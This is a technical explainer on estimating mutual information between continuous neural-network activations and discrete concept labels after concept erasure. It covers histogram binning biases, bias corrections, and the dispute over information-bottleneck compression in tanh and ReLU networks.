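# Estimating mutual information between continuous representations and discrete concept labels

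## Mutual information between an activation vector and a concept label

Concept erasure means editing a neural network's internal activations so that they no longer carry information about some attribute of the input, such as the gender of the person a biography describes. Researchers use it for fairness, since a model cannot base a decision on gender if nothing in its activations depends on gender. They also use it to study which concepts a model relies on, because if behavior changes after a concept is erased, the model was presumably using that concept. Both uses require measuring how much information about the concept remains in the activations.

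A *representation*, written X, is the vector of activations that a model computes for an input (or one coordinate or projection of that vector). A *concept label*, written Z, is a variable with K possible values attached to each input, such as a binary gender annotation. X is continuous and often has thousands of coordinates, while Z may have only two values. Mutual information, the standard measure of dependence in information theory, is well defined for such a pair, but it is hard to estimate from samples because the usual methods assume that both variables are discrete or that both are continuous.

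### What linear erasure leaves behind

*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, introduced the leading linear method. The method aims for linear guardedness, which means that no predictor of the form b + Wx achieves a lower expected loss on Z than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function. *LEACE* proves that this property holds exactly when every class has the same mean representation. Equal class means are sufficient by Jensen's inequality. The average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction, which for a linear predictor is the prediction at the class mean. If all the class means coincide, the predictor can therefore do no better than one that gives every input the same output.

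The LEACE eraser makes the class means equal while changing X as little as possible in mean squared distance. It rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, projects out the directions that covary with the label, and then undoes the rescaling. For a binary concept, this removes at most one dimension. After LEACE was applied to biographies embedded with the language model BERT, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

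Two classes with equal means can still differ in their spread or in finer details of their shape. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) point out in *MANCE* that LEACE leaves differences between the classes' covariance matrices, which a nonlinear probe (a classifier trained to predict the concept from the representation) can exploit. Across 39 combinations of language model and concept, their probe's accuracy after LEACE averaged 18.6 percentage points above that of always guessing the majority class, and it was at chance in only five. Removing the two directions in which the covariances differed most reduced the average gap to 8.9 points. The remaining gap presumably comes from covariance differences along other directions or from subtler features of the distributions.

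A difference in means can also survive within subgroups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chest X-rays in which the concept to hide was the presence of a chest tube and the legitimate task was to diagnose a collapsed lung. After LEACE, chest-tube status was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The paper proves that when a binary task label and a binary concept are associated, the means cannot match both overall and within each task label unless the representation loses its linear signal about the task. It also notes that LEACE guarantees equal means only on the data used to fit it, not on new inputs.

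A one-dimensional example shows the gap between equal means and real erasure. Let the two classes be equally common. In class 0, X is uniform on [−1, 1]; in class 1, X is uniform on [−2, 2]. Both means are zero, so X has zero covariance with the label, and LEACE finds no direction to remove and returns every x unchanged. Logistic regression on this data settles on a weight of zero. Yet anyone who observes x = 1.5 can name the class with certainty. (Even a linear rule can profit here, since linear guardedness concerns convex losses and not accuracy. The hand-picked rule "class 1 if x exceeds 1" is right 62.5% of the time, but logistic regression will not find it.)

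### Defining the information

*Label entropy* measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at X:

H(Z) = −Σ_z p(z) log p(z)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two equally likely classes have an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats. Observing x changes the class probabilities from p(z) to the posterior p(z|x), which has an entropy of its own. The average of that entropy over X is the conditional entropy H(Z|X), and mutual information is the drop in uncertainty:

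I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

It is zero exactly when X and Z are independent. *Leakage* is the value of I(X;Z) after erasure. (Erasure papers mostly report a stand-in for it, such as probe accuracy above a baseline.)

In the example, only two regions matter. The overall density of X is 3/8 on the inner region, from −1 to 1, and 1/8 on the outer region, where |x| lies between 1 and 2. So X falls in the inner region with probability 3/4. There class 0 has density 1/2 and class 1 has density 1/4, which makes the posterior 2/3 to 1/3 in favor of class 0, with an entropy of 0.637 nats. In the outer region only class 1 occurs and no uncertainty remains. The conditional entropy is therefore 3/4 × 0.637 = 0.477 nats, and

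I(X;Z) = 0.693 − 0.477 = 0.216 nats

This is about 31% of the label entropy, in data that a linear eraser regards as already clean.

The same number comes from comparing the classes' densities directly. Write f_z for the density of X in class z, and f for the overall density, the average of the f_z weighted by class frequency. Then

I(X;Z) = Σ_z p(z) KL(f_z ‖ f)

where KL(f_z ‖ f), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(f_z/f) over points drawn from class z. The sum is the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class densities. In the example, the divergence is log(4/3) = 0.288 for class 0 and exactly half that for class 1, and their average is again 0.216. Written this way, the formula makes it plain how demanding complete erasure is: leakage vanishes only if all the class densities coincide, and matching any fixed list of averages does not ensure that.

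Some representations have no density at all. A coordinate that has passed through a ReLU, an activation function that turns every negative number into zero, equals exactly zero for a sizable share of inputs. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*, start from a definition that covers this case too:

I(X;Z) = E[ log dP_XZ / d(P_X P_Z) ]

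The ratio inside the logarithm is a Radon–Nikodym derivative. At a point (x, z), it is the limit of the joint probability of a small ball around the point, divided by the probability the ball would have if X and Z were independent (the product of the marginals), as the radius shrinks to zero. For a discrete label, this limit is p(z|x)/p(z). In the example, it equals 4/3 for points of class 0, 2/3 for points of class 1 in the inner region, and 2 for points of class 1 in the outer region. These cases have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the average of the logarithms is again 0.216.

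Leakage lies between 0 and H(Z), no matter how many dimensions X has. The lower bound follows from Jensen's inequality. For the upper bound, p(z|x) is at most 1, so the ratio p(z|x)/p(z) is at most 1/p(z), and the average of log(1/p(z)) is H(Z) by definition.

### Why the label makes the problem finite

That upper limit matters because the information between a representation and the network's input has no such limit. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews proofs that this information is infinite in a deterministic network with continuous inputs for many common activation functions, including tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU. Roughly speaking, exact activations determine some real-valued feature of the input to unlimited precision, which amounts to unlimited information. Any finite estimate of that quantity mostly reflects the estimation method. Leakage,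 by contrast, has a finite true value, and a well-tuned estimator with enough data can get close to it.

Treating the N samples in a dataset as the entire distribution can badly overestimate the mutual information. As Geiger notes, most networks map distinct inputs to distinct activation vectors, so each vector in the dataset occurs once, with one label, and a lookup table recovers every label. A thousand draws from the running example would then give an estimate of 0.693 nats, or very nearly. To get near 0.216, an estimator has to pool neighboring points and treat the region they occupy as uniform.

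### Processing cannot add information

The data processing inequality states that if one computes Y from X alone, with or without added randomness, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z)

Equality holds when Y retains all the information X has about Z. An invertible map always preserves this information, so multiplying every activation by ten does not change the leakage. Belrose and colleagues use the inequality to justify erasure, because anything a network computes from an edited vector alone can carry no more information about the concept than the vector does.

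The inequality also implies that most practical methods estimate a lower bound on leakage. A probe's prediction and the histogram bin that x falls into are both functions of X, so the true information in either is at most the leakage. LEACE also targets a lower bound, the information that linear predictors can use, which is zero in the running example while leakage is 0.216 nats. However, the inequality is guaranteed only for true values. Geiger argues that *estimates* of mutual information need not satisfy it, so an estimated rise from one layer to the next does not prove that the later layer contains more information.

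The inequality does not cover an eraser that takes the label as an input, since its output is no longer a function of X alone. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, ran into this with QLEACE, an eraser that equalizes both the means and the covariances of the classes by applying a different affine map to each class. In the running example, it scales class 0 by 1.5 and class 1 by 0.75, after which both are uniform on [−1.5, 1.5] and leakage is zero. With images, however, QLEACE can add information about the label. Pixel values fill a bounded cube, and the maps turn that cube into a different slanted box for each class. Some modern image classifiers trained on such data did poorly for roughly 16 epochs, after which their loss dropped sharply and ended up lower than on the unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. Their label-free variant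 avoids it but leaves some of the covariance differences in place.

### Erasing more than the means

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) states the goal of nonlinear erasure as making the class-conditional distributions identical after the edit, or equivalently, as I(f(X);Z) = 0 for an eraser f. A constant f meets this goal but destroys the representation, so the eraser should also keep as much of the remaining information as possible.

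In the running example, a function of x alone can remove the leakage and still vary with x. The function leaves x unchanged between −1 and 1, subtracts 1 from x between 1 and 2, and adds 1 to x between −2 and −1. Class 0 stays uniform on [−1, 1]. The outer half of class 1 now lies evenly over the same interval as its inner half, so class 1 also becomes uniform on [−1, 1], and leakage drops from 0.216 to zero. No linear map of a single coordinate can do this, because multiplying by any nonzero number is invertible.

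The fold was easy to find because both densities were known, but with real activations they have to be estimated or matched indirectly. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that brings the class densities together, and report that the concept gets steadily harder to recover as the projection keeps fewer dimensions. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, guarantee perfect erasure, but they assume that representations take finitely many values with a known distribution, which is hard to estimate from little data. Saillenfest fits a separate transformation to each class and chooses which to apply using the input's *predicted* class. The eraser is therefore a function of X alone and cannot add label information, but each wrong prediction applies the wrong transformation, so the densities don't match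 exactly.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no tractable edit can prevent every nonlinear adversary from predicting the concept while leaving the rest of the representation intact. They observe that, in the worst case, the activation vector X could contain the label Z in encrypted form. The encrypted label would contribute fully to the mutual information, even though no feasible probe could read it. Requiring zero mutual information is therefore stricter than requiring that nobody can predict the concept, and in principle the two standards can differ greatly. How often they do in trained networks is a separate question.

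### Why three entropies do not add up

A familiar identity seems to offer a shortcut to estimating all this:

I(X;Z) = H(X) + H(Z) − H(X,Z)

One way to estimate mutual information is to estimate three entropies separately and combine them. This works for two discrete variables, and also for two continuous ones if each entropy is replaced by a differential entropy, −∫ f log f. Gao and colleagues call such methods 3H estimators and count most earlier estimators among them.

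Nearest-neighbor estimates of differential entropy cannot be used to compute mutual information as H(X) + H(Z) − H(X, Z) when X is a continuous activation vector and Z is a discrete label. A standard estimator takes each sample's distance ρ to its kth nearest neighbor and averages log(N c ρ^d / k) over the N samples, plus a constant that depends on k. Here d is the dimension and c is the volume of a unit ball. Short distances indicate high density and hence low entropy. When labels are coded as 0 and 1, any sample that shares its label with at least k others has its kth neighbor at distance zero, so the estimate of H(Z) is minus infinity. The distances for X, and for X and Z jointly, stay positive as long as no two activation vectors coincide, so those terms are finite and cannot cancel the infinite one. Gao and colleagues show that the resulting estimate of mutual information is minus infinity,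 although mutual information can never be negative.

One way around it is to keep every entropy on the side of X:

I(X;Z) = h(X) − Σ_z p(z) h(X|Z=z)

where h is differential entropy. In the running example this gives 1.2555 − 1.0397, or 0.216 nats as before. It works as long as X has a density within each class. An *atom*, a single value that X takes with positive probability, breaks it again, because a variable that is part atom and part density has no well-defined entropy of either kind. The zeros of a ReLU are atoms. The density ratio still exists at such points, which is why Gao and colleagues built their estimator to average its logarithm directly, without computing any entropy along the way.

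## Histogram estimates and the two errors caused by bin width

The simplest way to pool neighboring points is to sort them into bins. A histogram estimate of leakage takes three steps:

1. Divide the range of X into B bins. If X has several coordinates, the bins are the cells of a grid.
2. For each class z and bin b, count the samples of that class in that bin, n_zb. Also count all the samples in the bin, n_b.
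3. Put these counts into the formula for discrete mutual information, treating the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities:

Î = Σ_z Σ_b (n_zb / N) log( N n_zb / (N_z n_b) )

Pairs with no samples contribute zero. An estimate that uses frequencies in place of probabilities is called a *plug-in estimate*. The ratio inside the logarithm estimates the density ratio p(z|x)/p(z). Suppose 1,000 samples from the running example divide evenly between the classes, and 125 of them, all from class 1, fall in the bin between 1 and 2. The ratio for class 1 in that bin is 1000 × 125 / (500 × 125) = 2, which equals the exact density ratio.

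Let I_B be the true mutual information between the label and the bin number. The estimate approaches I_B as N grows with the bins held fixed. Its total error then splits into two parts:

Î − I(X;Z) = [I_B − I(X;Z)] + [Î − I_B]

The first bracket is the *coarse-graining error*, which comes from treating everything inside a bin as alike and is never positive. The average of the second bracket is the *sampling bias*, which comes from having few samples per bin and is usually positive. Narrower bins generally bring the coarse-graining error closer to zero but increase the sampling bias.

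### Information lost inside bins

By the data processing inequality, I_B ≤ I(X;Z) for any choice of bins. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) treats binning as a series of lower bounds that increase toward the true information as the bins get finer.

In the running example, class 0 is uniform on [−1, 1], class 1 is uniform on [−2, 2], and the leakage is 0.216 nats. With unlimited data and equal-width bins on [−2, 2], the binned data contain the following amounts:

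| Bins | True information in the binned data (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.216 |
| 5 | 0.166 |
| 6 | 0.144 |
| 8 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0.173 |
| 30 | 0.201 |

Two bins separate negative from positive values, which gives no information about the label because both classes are symmetric around zero. Three bins have edges at −2/3 and 2/3. Each outer bin combines the region where only class 1 occurs with a strip where class 0 is twice as common as class 1, so it contains 1/3 class 0 and 2/3 class 1. In the middle bin the proportions are reversed. The remaining label entropy is 0.6365 nats in every bin, so the binned data contain 0.6931 − 0.6365 = 0.0566 nats of information about the label. Four bins have edges at −1 and 1, where the class proportions change, so they lose no information. Five bins have edges at ±0.4 and ±1.2, so two of them straddle those points and some information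 is lost.

Splitting a bin can never lower I_B, because the old bin number is a function of the new one and the data processing inequality applies again. The gain equals the bin's probability times the mutual information between the half and the label among samples in that bin. If both halves have the same class proportions, the gain is zero, which is why going from four bins to eight changes nothing. Going from three to six, or from five to ten, raises the value. Going from four to five lowers it, which is possible because the five bins do not subdivide the four, and happens because the new edges separate the classes less well.

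In this example, only the bins that contain −1 or 1 lose information, and they hold less probability as they get narrower. When B is 2, 6, 10, 14, ..., each of those points is at the middle of a bin, and the loss is 0.43/B nats.

### Information added by chance

Now suppose N is finite and the label is independent of X, as it would be after perfect erasure. The class proportions still vary from bin to bin by chance. Since the true mutual information is zero and the estimate is never negative, any error this variation causes must be upward.

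The size of this bias follows from the bias of plug-in entropy. Take a discrete variable with m possible values, true probabilities p_i and observed frequencies p̂_i. Paninski shows that the plug-in entropy falls short of the true entropy, on average, by the average of KL(p̂ ‖ p). For large N this divergence is close to

½ Σ_i (p̂_i − p_i)² / p_i

The variance of p̂_i is p_i(1 − p_i)/N, so each term of the sum averages (1 − p_i)/N and the whole sum averages (m − 1)/N. Plug-in entropy is therefore too low by about (m − 1)/(2N). Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, applies this to each term of H(bin) + H(Z) − H(bin, Z). The three variables have B, K and BK possible values, and the biases add up to

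[ −(B − 1) − (K − 1) + (BK − 1) ] / (2N) = (B − 1)(K − 1) / (2N)

The numerator, (B − 1)(K − 1), is the number of degrees of freedom in the chi-square test of independence for a table with B columns and K rows. This is because, by a theorem of Samuel Wilks, 2NÎ approaches a chi-square distribution with that many degrees of freedom if the label and the bin are independent. The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom. Bâ checked this by simulating independent two-by-two tables, for which the mean should be 1. The average of 2NÎ was 1.05 with 50 samples and 1.00 with 500.

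With N = 10,000, K = 2 and 30 bins, the bias is 29/20,000, or 0.0015 nats. The chi-square distribution also gives a standard deviation of about 0.0004 nats and puts 95% of estimates below 0.0021 nats. An estimate of 0.0018 nats from an erased representation is therefore compatible with no leakage.

A bias this small matters only when the true mutual information is also small, as researchers usually hope it is after erasure. Bâ gives an example from motor insurance, with three driver age classes and four claim severity classes, where the true mutual information is 0.0097 nats. With 100 policyholders, the bias is about 0.03 nats, three times the true value.

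Splitting bins never lowers the plug-in estimate either, on any sample. The observed frequencies are themselves a probability distribution, so the data processing inequality applies to them. *On the Theory and Algorithm for rigorous discretization* (2014) proves this for partitions that double in size. As bins are repeatedly halved, the estimate rises or stays the same even if the label is pure noise, so a rise alone is not evidence that finer bins have recovered real information.

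The bias grows quickly with the number of coordinates. With thirty bins per coordinate, two coordinates make 900 cells, and the formula gives a bias of 0.045 nats. Three coordinates make 27,000 cells, and the formula gives 1.35 nats, nearly twice the label entropy of 0.693 nats. The plug-in estimate cannot exceed the entropy of the observed labels, so it cannot be that high. The formula fails here because its derivation relies on observed frequencies being close to the true probabilities, and they are not when there are fewer samples than cells.

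### One sample per bin

As the cells multiply, the estimate levels off at the label entropy. Suppose every sample has a bin to itself. Then n_zb = n_b = 1 for each occupied pair, and the ratio inside the logarithm becomes N/N_z. The estimate is

Î = Σ_z (N_z / N) log(N / N_z)

This is the plug-in estimate of H(Z), which does not depend on X. Panzeri and Treves (1996) describe this outcome for recordings of neurons in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*. It occurs whenever no bin contains more than one class, even if some bins contain several samples.

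If 10,000 samples fall at random into 27,000 equally likely cells, about 69% of them are alone in their cell. If a fair coin decides each label, independently of everything else, the average estimate is 0.58 nats, which is most of the label's entropy of 0.69 nats.

Paninski proves that histogram estimates converge to the true mutual information if the number of cells (label–bin pairs) grows more slowly than the sample size N and the bins eventually resolve all the detail in X. If the number of cells instead grows in proportion to N, the entropy estimates keep a fixed bias as the sample grows, while their variance shrinks toward zero. Repeated runs then produce similar but wrong estimates, and error bars based on the spread between runs don't reflect the bias.

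### How the two errors combine

The formula (B − 1)(K − 1)/(2N) assumes that every class can land in every bin. In the running example class 0 never falls beyond ±1, so the outer bins always contain class 1 alone and chance cannot disturb their proportions. Panzeri and Treves derive a version that covers such cases:

bias ≈ [ Σ_z B_z − B − (K − 1) ] / (2N)

Here B_z is the number of bins in which class z has nonzero probability, and B is the number in which at least one class does. If every class has nonzero probability in every bin, this formula reduces to the earlier one. If only one class has nonzero probability in each bin, the B_z sum to B and the bias is −(K − 1)/(2N). The plug-in estimate of mutual information can therefore be biased downward, and Paninski corrects earlier claims in the literature on this point.

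With 30 bins on the running example, samples from class 0 can fall in 16 bins and samples from class 1 can fall in all 30. For N = 10,000 the sampling bias is therefore 15/20,000, or 0.00075 nats. The coarse-graining error is −0.0144 nats, nearly 20 times as large, and the average estimate is about 0.202 nats. At 130 bins the two errors are each about 0.0033 nats in size, with opposite signs, so they cancel. At 1,000 bins there is no coarse-graining error because bin edges happen to fall on −1 and 1, but sampling bias raises the estimate to about 0.241 nats.

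The bin width at which the two errors cancel depends on the densities, which nobody knows in practice. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, found that the best bin size was about 100 samples for one data set of 10,000 points and about 600 for another. For continuous signals, *Mutual Information as a Figure of Merit for Optical Fiber Systems* (2014) also varied the histogram, from 2 to 500 bins per dimension, and obtained estimates that ran from too low to far too high.

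If erasure leaves no leakage, binning has no information to discard, so the only error is sampling bias and few bins give the most accurate estimate. But few bins can also give an estimate near zero when leakage is present, as two bins do in the running example. A low estimate from a coarse histogram is therefore weak evidence of erasure. A high estimate from a fine histogram is also weak evidence of leakage, because sampling bias can inflate it.

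### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Equal-width bins divide the range of X into intervals of the same length. Where the data are sparse, as in the tails of a bell curve, each bin may hold only a handful of samples. One extreme activation can stretch the range so far that nearly all the other samples fall into a few bins. If the researcher fixes the bin width in advance, the estimate also depends on the scale of the activations, although the true leakage does not. Geiger points out that enlarging a representation has the same effect on the estimate as shrinking the bins.

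Equal-count bins have their edges at quantiles of the pooled data, so each bin holds about N/B samples. Any increasing transformation of X leaves the assignment of samples to bins unchanged, and so does making an outlier more extreme. Repeated values can make the counts unequal, because samples that all equal zero must fall in the same bin, however many there are. With several coordinates, equal counts along each axis do not guarantee equal counts in the grid cells, because correlated coordinates leave some cells crowded and others empty.

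Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues (2009), in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, recommend equal-count bins for brain signals because, for a given number of bins, they maximize the entropy of the bin number, which limits how much information the bins can convey. This argument is weaker for a binary label, which carries at most log 2 nats. Two bins can already convey that much, so the estimate then depends on whether the edges fall where the class proportions change.

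Equal-count bins can lose more information than equal-width bins. In the running example, four equal-count bins have edges at −2/3, 0 and 2/3. They capture 0.057 nats, the same as three equal-width bins, whereas four equal-width bins capture all 0.216. Eight equal-count bins include edges at −1 and 1 and also capture all of it. Neither scheme is better in general, but equal-count bins make the sampling bias more predictable because no bin is close to empty.

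Bins with equal counts across the pooled data can still have unequal counts within one class. A bin of 100 samples may contain only one or two from a rare class.

The theory of sampling bias assumes that the bins were chosen without looking at the data, as Paninski stresses. Using quantiles of X as bin edges violates this assumption only slightly, but choosing the edges that maximize the estimate is a serious violation because it favors edges that reflect chance differences between the classes.

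### Subtracting the bias

The leading term of the bias is known, so it can be subtracted. The *Miller–Madow correction* adds (m̂ − 1)/(2N) to each plug-in entropy, where m̂ is the number of occupied bins or cells. For mutual information in a well-filled table, this means subtracting (B − 1)(K − 1)/(2N). Bâ notes that the subtraction does not increase the variance. It also does not change the result of a test of independence if the threshold is lowered by the same amount.

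It is hard to know how many bins each class's samples can fall in. Counting every bin in the grid overstates the bias when some classes can't produce samples in some bins, while counting only occupied bins understates it because more samples would have filled more bins. The *Panzeri–Treves correction* estimates a number in between. For each class, it starts with a candidate number of possible bins, uses Bayes' rule to reconstruct plausible probabilities for them, and computes how many bins the available samples would be expected to occupy. The estimate is the candidate for which the expected count matches the observed one.

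Panzeri and Treves tested this on simulated neurons with 16 stimuli and 16 equal-count bins. The uncorrected estimate needed 256 trials per stimulus to reduce its sampling bias to the size of the small loss from binning. Their correction reached the same precision with about 16 trials per stimulus, or one per bin.

*Quadratic extrapolation* avoids counting bins. It assumes that the average estimate follows a curve of the form I_B + a/N + c/N², and computes the estimate on the full data, on random halves and on random quarters. Three values determine the three unknowns, and solving for the first gives

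I_B ≈ (8 Î_full − 6 Î_half + Î_quarter) / 3

A third approach estimates the bias by shuffling the labels among the samples. Shuffling destroys any real dependence, so any mutual information the histogram still gives is due to chance, and its average over many shuffles estimates the bias. In the running example with 30 bins, this estimate is 0.0015 nats, about twice the actual bias of 0.00075 nats. The estimate is too large because shuffling puts class 0 labels in the outer bins, which class 0 never reaches in the real data, so the class proportions in those bins can now vary by chance.

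Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, propose corrections to both shuffling and extrapolation. Their *scaled shuffle* assumes that the bias of the real data is a constant fraction of the bias of the shuffled data, and estimates that fraction by comparing the full sample with a smaller one. Their other method replaces the quadratic curve with a + b/(1 + cN). The quadratic curve goes to infinity as N approaches zero, but plug-in information stays finite, so the quadratic curve fits poorly when samples are small.

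In tests on simulated neurons that respond to a mouse's position, the methods estimated a measure closely related to mutual information, in bits per spike. The plug-in estimate was 0.26 too high on average. Quadratic extrapolation was still 0.18 too high, and subtracting the shuffled value made the estimate 0.21 too low. The scaled shuffle and the bounded curve came within 0.05 of the true value.

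### Where the corrections fail

The grid of 27,000 equally likely cells shows how each method behaves when samples are scarce. The table gives the average result for N = 10,000 and two equally common classes in three situations. In the first, the label is independent of the cell. In the second, each cell has a majority class with 90% of its probability, and each class is the majority in half the cells. In the third, the cell determines the label. All values are in nats.

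| | Independent | 90% majority | Determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True information | 0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Plug-in estimate | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Bias formula, counting all cells | −0.77 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| Bias formula, counting occupied cells | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Quadratic extrapolation | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Subtracting shuffled labels | 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Scaled shuffle (full sample and halves) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

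Counting all cells in the Miller–Madow correction gives negative values, which are impossible for mutual information. Counting only occupied cells barely changes the estimate. Paninski shows that in the most undersampled cases the correction raises an entropy estimate by only half a nat, however large the true shortfall. In a mutual information estimate, even that half nat cancels when each of the N samples is alone in its bin, because there are N occupied bins and N occupied label–bin pairs, so H(bin) and H(bin, Z) receive the same correction.

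Quadratic extrapolation fails because the estimates from the full sample, the halves and the quarters are all close to the label entropy, so extrapolating from them also gives a value near the label entropy.

Subtracting the estimate for shuffled labels is the most misleading way to measure leakage. It is correct when the label is independent of the representation, so a check on random labels would make it look reliable. But it gives only 0.11 nats when the bin reveals the label completely. With one sample per bin, the real and shuffled data both give H(Z), so the difference is zero whatever the leakage, and a representation could appear free of leakage only because the bins were too narrow.

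The scaled shuffle is exact at both extremes. In between, it is 0.07 nats too high but much better than the others. Its assumption of a constant fraction holds only approximately when most cells contain one sample or none.

### How many bins the data can support

How well these methods work depends on the number of samples per bin within each class, N_z/B. Magri and colleagues tested several of them on simulated brain signals with two coordinates of six bins each, so B = 36. The plug-in estimate needed about 100 samples per bin in each class before its bias became negligible. With the Panzeri–Treves correction or quadratic extrapolation, about three were enough.

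For 10,000 samples in two equal classes, those ratios allow about 50 cells without correction and about 1,700 with it. With 1,700 cells, a histogram can have at most 41 bins on each of two coordinates, 11 on each of three, or two on each of ten. A full layer of a language model has thousands of coordinates, so histograms suit single coordinates and low-dimensional projections. Studies that bin whole layers run into the saturation just described.

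When there are a few coordinates, it also helps to shuffle each coordinate's values across samples within each class, independently of the other coordinates. This removes the correlations between coordinates but preserves each coordinate's distribution. The entropy of the shuffled data can then be computed either from the sparsely filled grid or by summing the entropies of the separate coordinates, which needs far fewer samples. The two results would agree with unlimited data, so the grid entropy minus the sum estimates the bias that the sparse grid causes in the entropy within a class. Adding this usually negative difference to Î cancels most of the upward bias. Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, recommend combining this technique with one of the other corrections. In tests by Magri and colleagues, the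 combination was accurate with about two samples per cell in each class. Strong correlations between coordinates can make it overcorrect slightly.

Within these limits, Panzeri and Treves suggest increasing B until the corrected estimate stops changing much. Sheintuch and colleagues did this for real neurons by dividing a mouse's track into more and more bins. The plug-in value kept rising, while their corrected values leveled off at 32 bins of about 2.5 centimeters each. Doubling B at each step is best because the new bins then subdivide the old ones, so the true binned information cannot fall. The estimate can still level off before the bins are narrow enough. With unlimited data from the running example, going from 5 bins to 10 raises the information only from 0.166 to 0.173 nats, which looks like convergence, but at 20 bins, edges fall at −1 and 1 and the value jumps to 0.216.

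## The dispute over binned activations in neural network layers

From 2017 on, several groups binned the activations of whole layers to see how information changes as a network learns, and they drew opposite conclusions from nearly identical networks. They estimated *label information*, which is I(X;Z), the same quantity as leakage, except that Z is the label the network is learning to predict. They also estimated *input information*, the mutual information between the activations and the network's input. Most of the dispute concerned input information, but the faults it exposed in binning also affect estimates of label information.

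### Thirty bins on a tanh network

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks on an artificial task. Each input is one of the 4,096 possible strings of twelve binary digits, all equally likely. The label is binary and almost determined by the input, which carries 0.99 bits (0.686 nats) of information about it. The layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, and the hidden units used tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

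At successive points in training, they divided that interval into 30 equal bins, noted which bin each unit's activation fell into, and treated a layer's list of bin numbers as a single discrete variable. The input determines the bin numbers, so the binned layer's mutual information with the input equals the entropy of that variable. They repeated the procedure for 50 random initializations.

The results showed two phases. Label information rose for a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), which they called fitting. Input information then fell over thousands of epochs, which they called compression. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data, and suggested that compression largely explains why trained networks avoid overfitting.

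These estimates cover all 4,096 inputs and use the known label probabilities, so they contain no sampling error and the bias formula for histograms does not apply. Any error comes from coarse-graining. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) explain in *Information Bottleneck* that a randomly initialized network with an invertible activation function almost certainly gives every input a different activation vector. In exact arithmetic, each hidden tanh layer therefore identifies the input completely, and throughout training it holds log 4096, or 8.32 nats, of information about the input and 0.686 nats about the label. The plotted values rose and fell only because sorting the activations into 30 bins preserved different amounts of this information as training proceeded.

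### A different activation function and a different range

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced both phases with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018). They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit and so no natural range to divide into bins. After training the network, they found the largest activation any unit had reached at any point and placed 100 equal bins between the minimum and that maximum. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, with no sign of compression.

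Saxe and colleagues found the same difference in larger networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, when they replaced binning with an estimator that assumes a small amount of Gaussian noise in the activations. Tanh networks also compressed when every update used the full data set, so randomness in the updates could not have caused the compression.

Their explanation uses a single hidden unit that multiplies a standard normal input by a weight and applies tanh. They sort its activations into 30 equal bins from −1 to 1. With a small weight, the activations cluster around zero and occupy a few central bins. A larger weight spreads them across more bins. With a very large weight, tanh saturates, and nearly every activation falls in one of the two outermost bins. Training tends to increase the weights, so the binned estimate of mutual information with the input first rises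 and then falls.

The effect on label information depends on the label. The table gives the mutual information, in nats, between the binned activation and each of two binary labels. One label is the sign of the input, and the other is whether the input is among the half of inputs farthest from zero.

| Weight | Input information | Label: sign | Label: far from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.83 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
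| 1 | 3.38 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Very large | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Since tanh is invertible, the exact activation determines both labels at every weight, and the true label information is always 0.69 nats. The bins preserve the sign at every weight because one of their edges is at zero. They lose the other label as the unit saturates, because moderate and extreme inputs of the same sign end up in the same bin. A researcher therefore cannot infer from a fall in input information whether a particular label is still recoverable.

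Changing the bins can also make the compression disappear. Saxe and colleagues spaced the bin edges evenly over the values that enter tanh, which makes the bins very narrow near activations of −1 and 1. Most layers of the same tanh network then showed no compression. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, mutual information with the input stayed at its maximum of 8.32 nats in most layers. It fell only in the smallest layers near the end of training, when saturation was strong enough that different activations were rounded to the same value.

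Lorenzen and colleagues recount that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together" while the paper by Saxe's group was still under review. They accused the group of estimating mutual information incorrectly and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe's group tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase. Another team later applied its own estimator to the ReLU example and found both phases.

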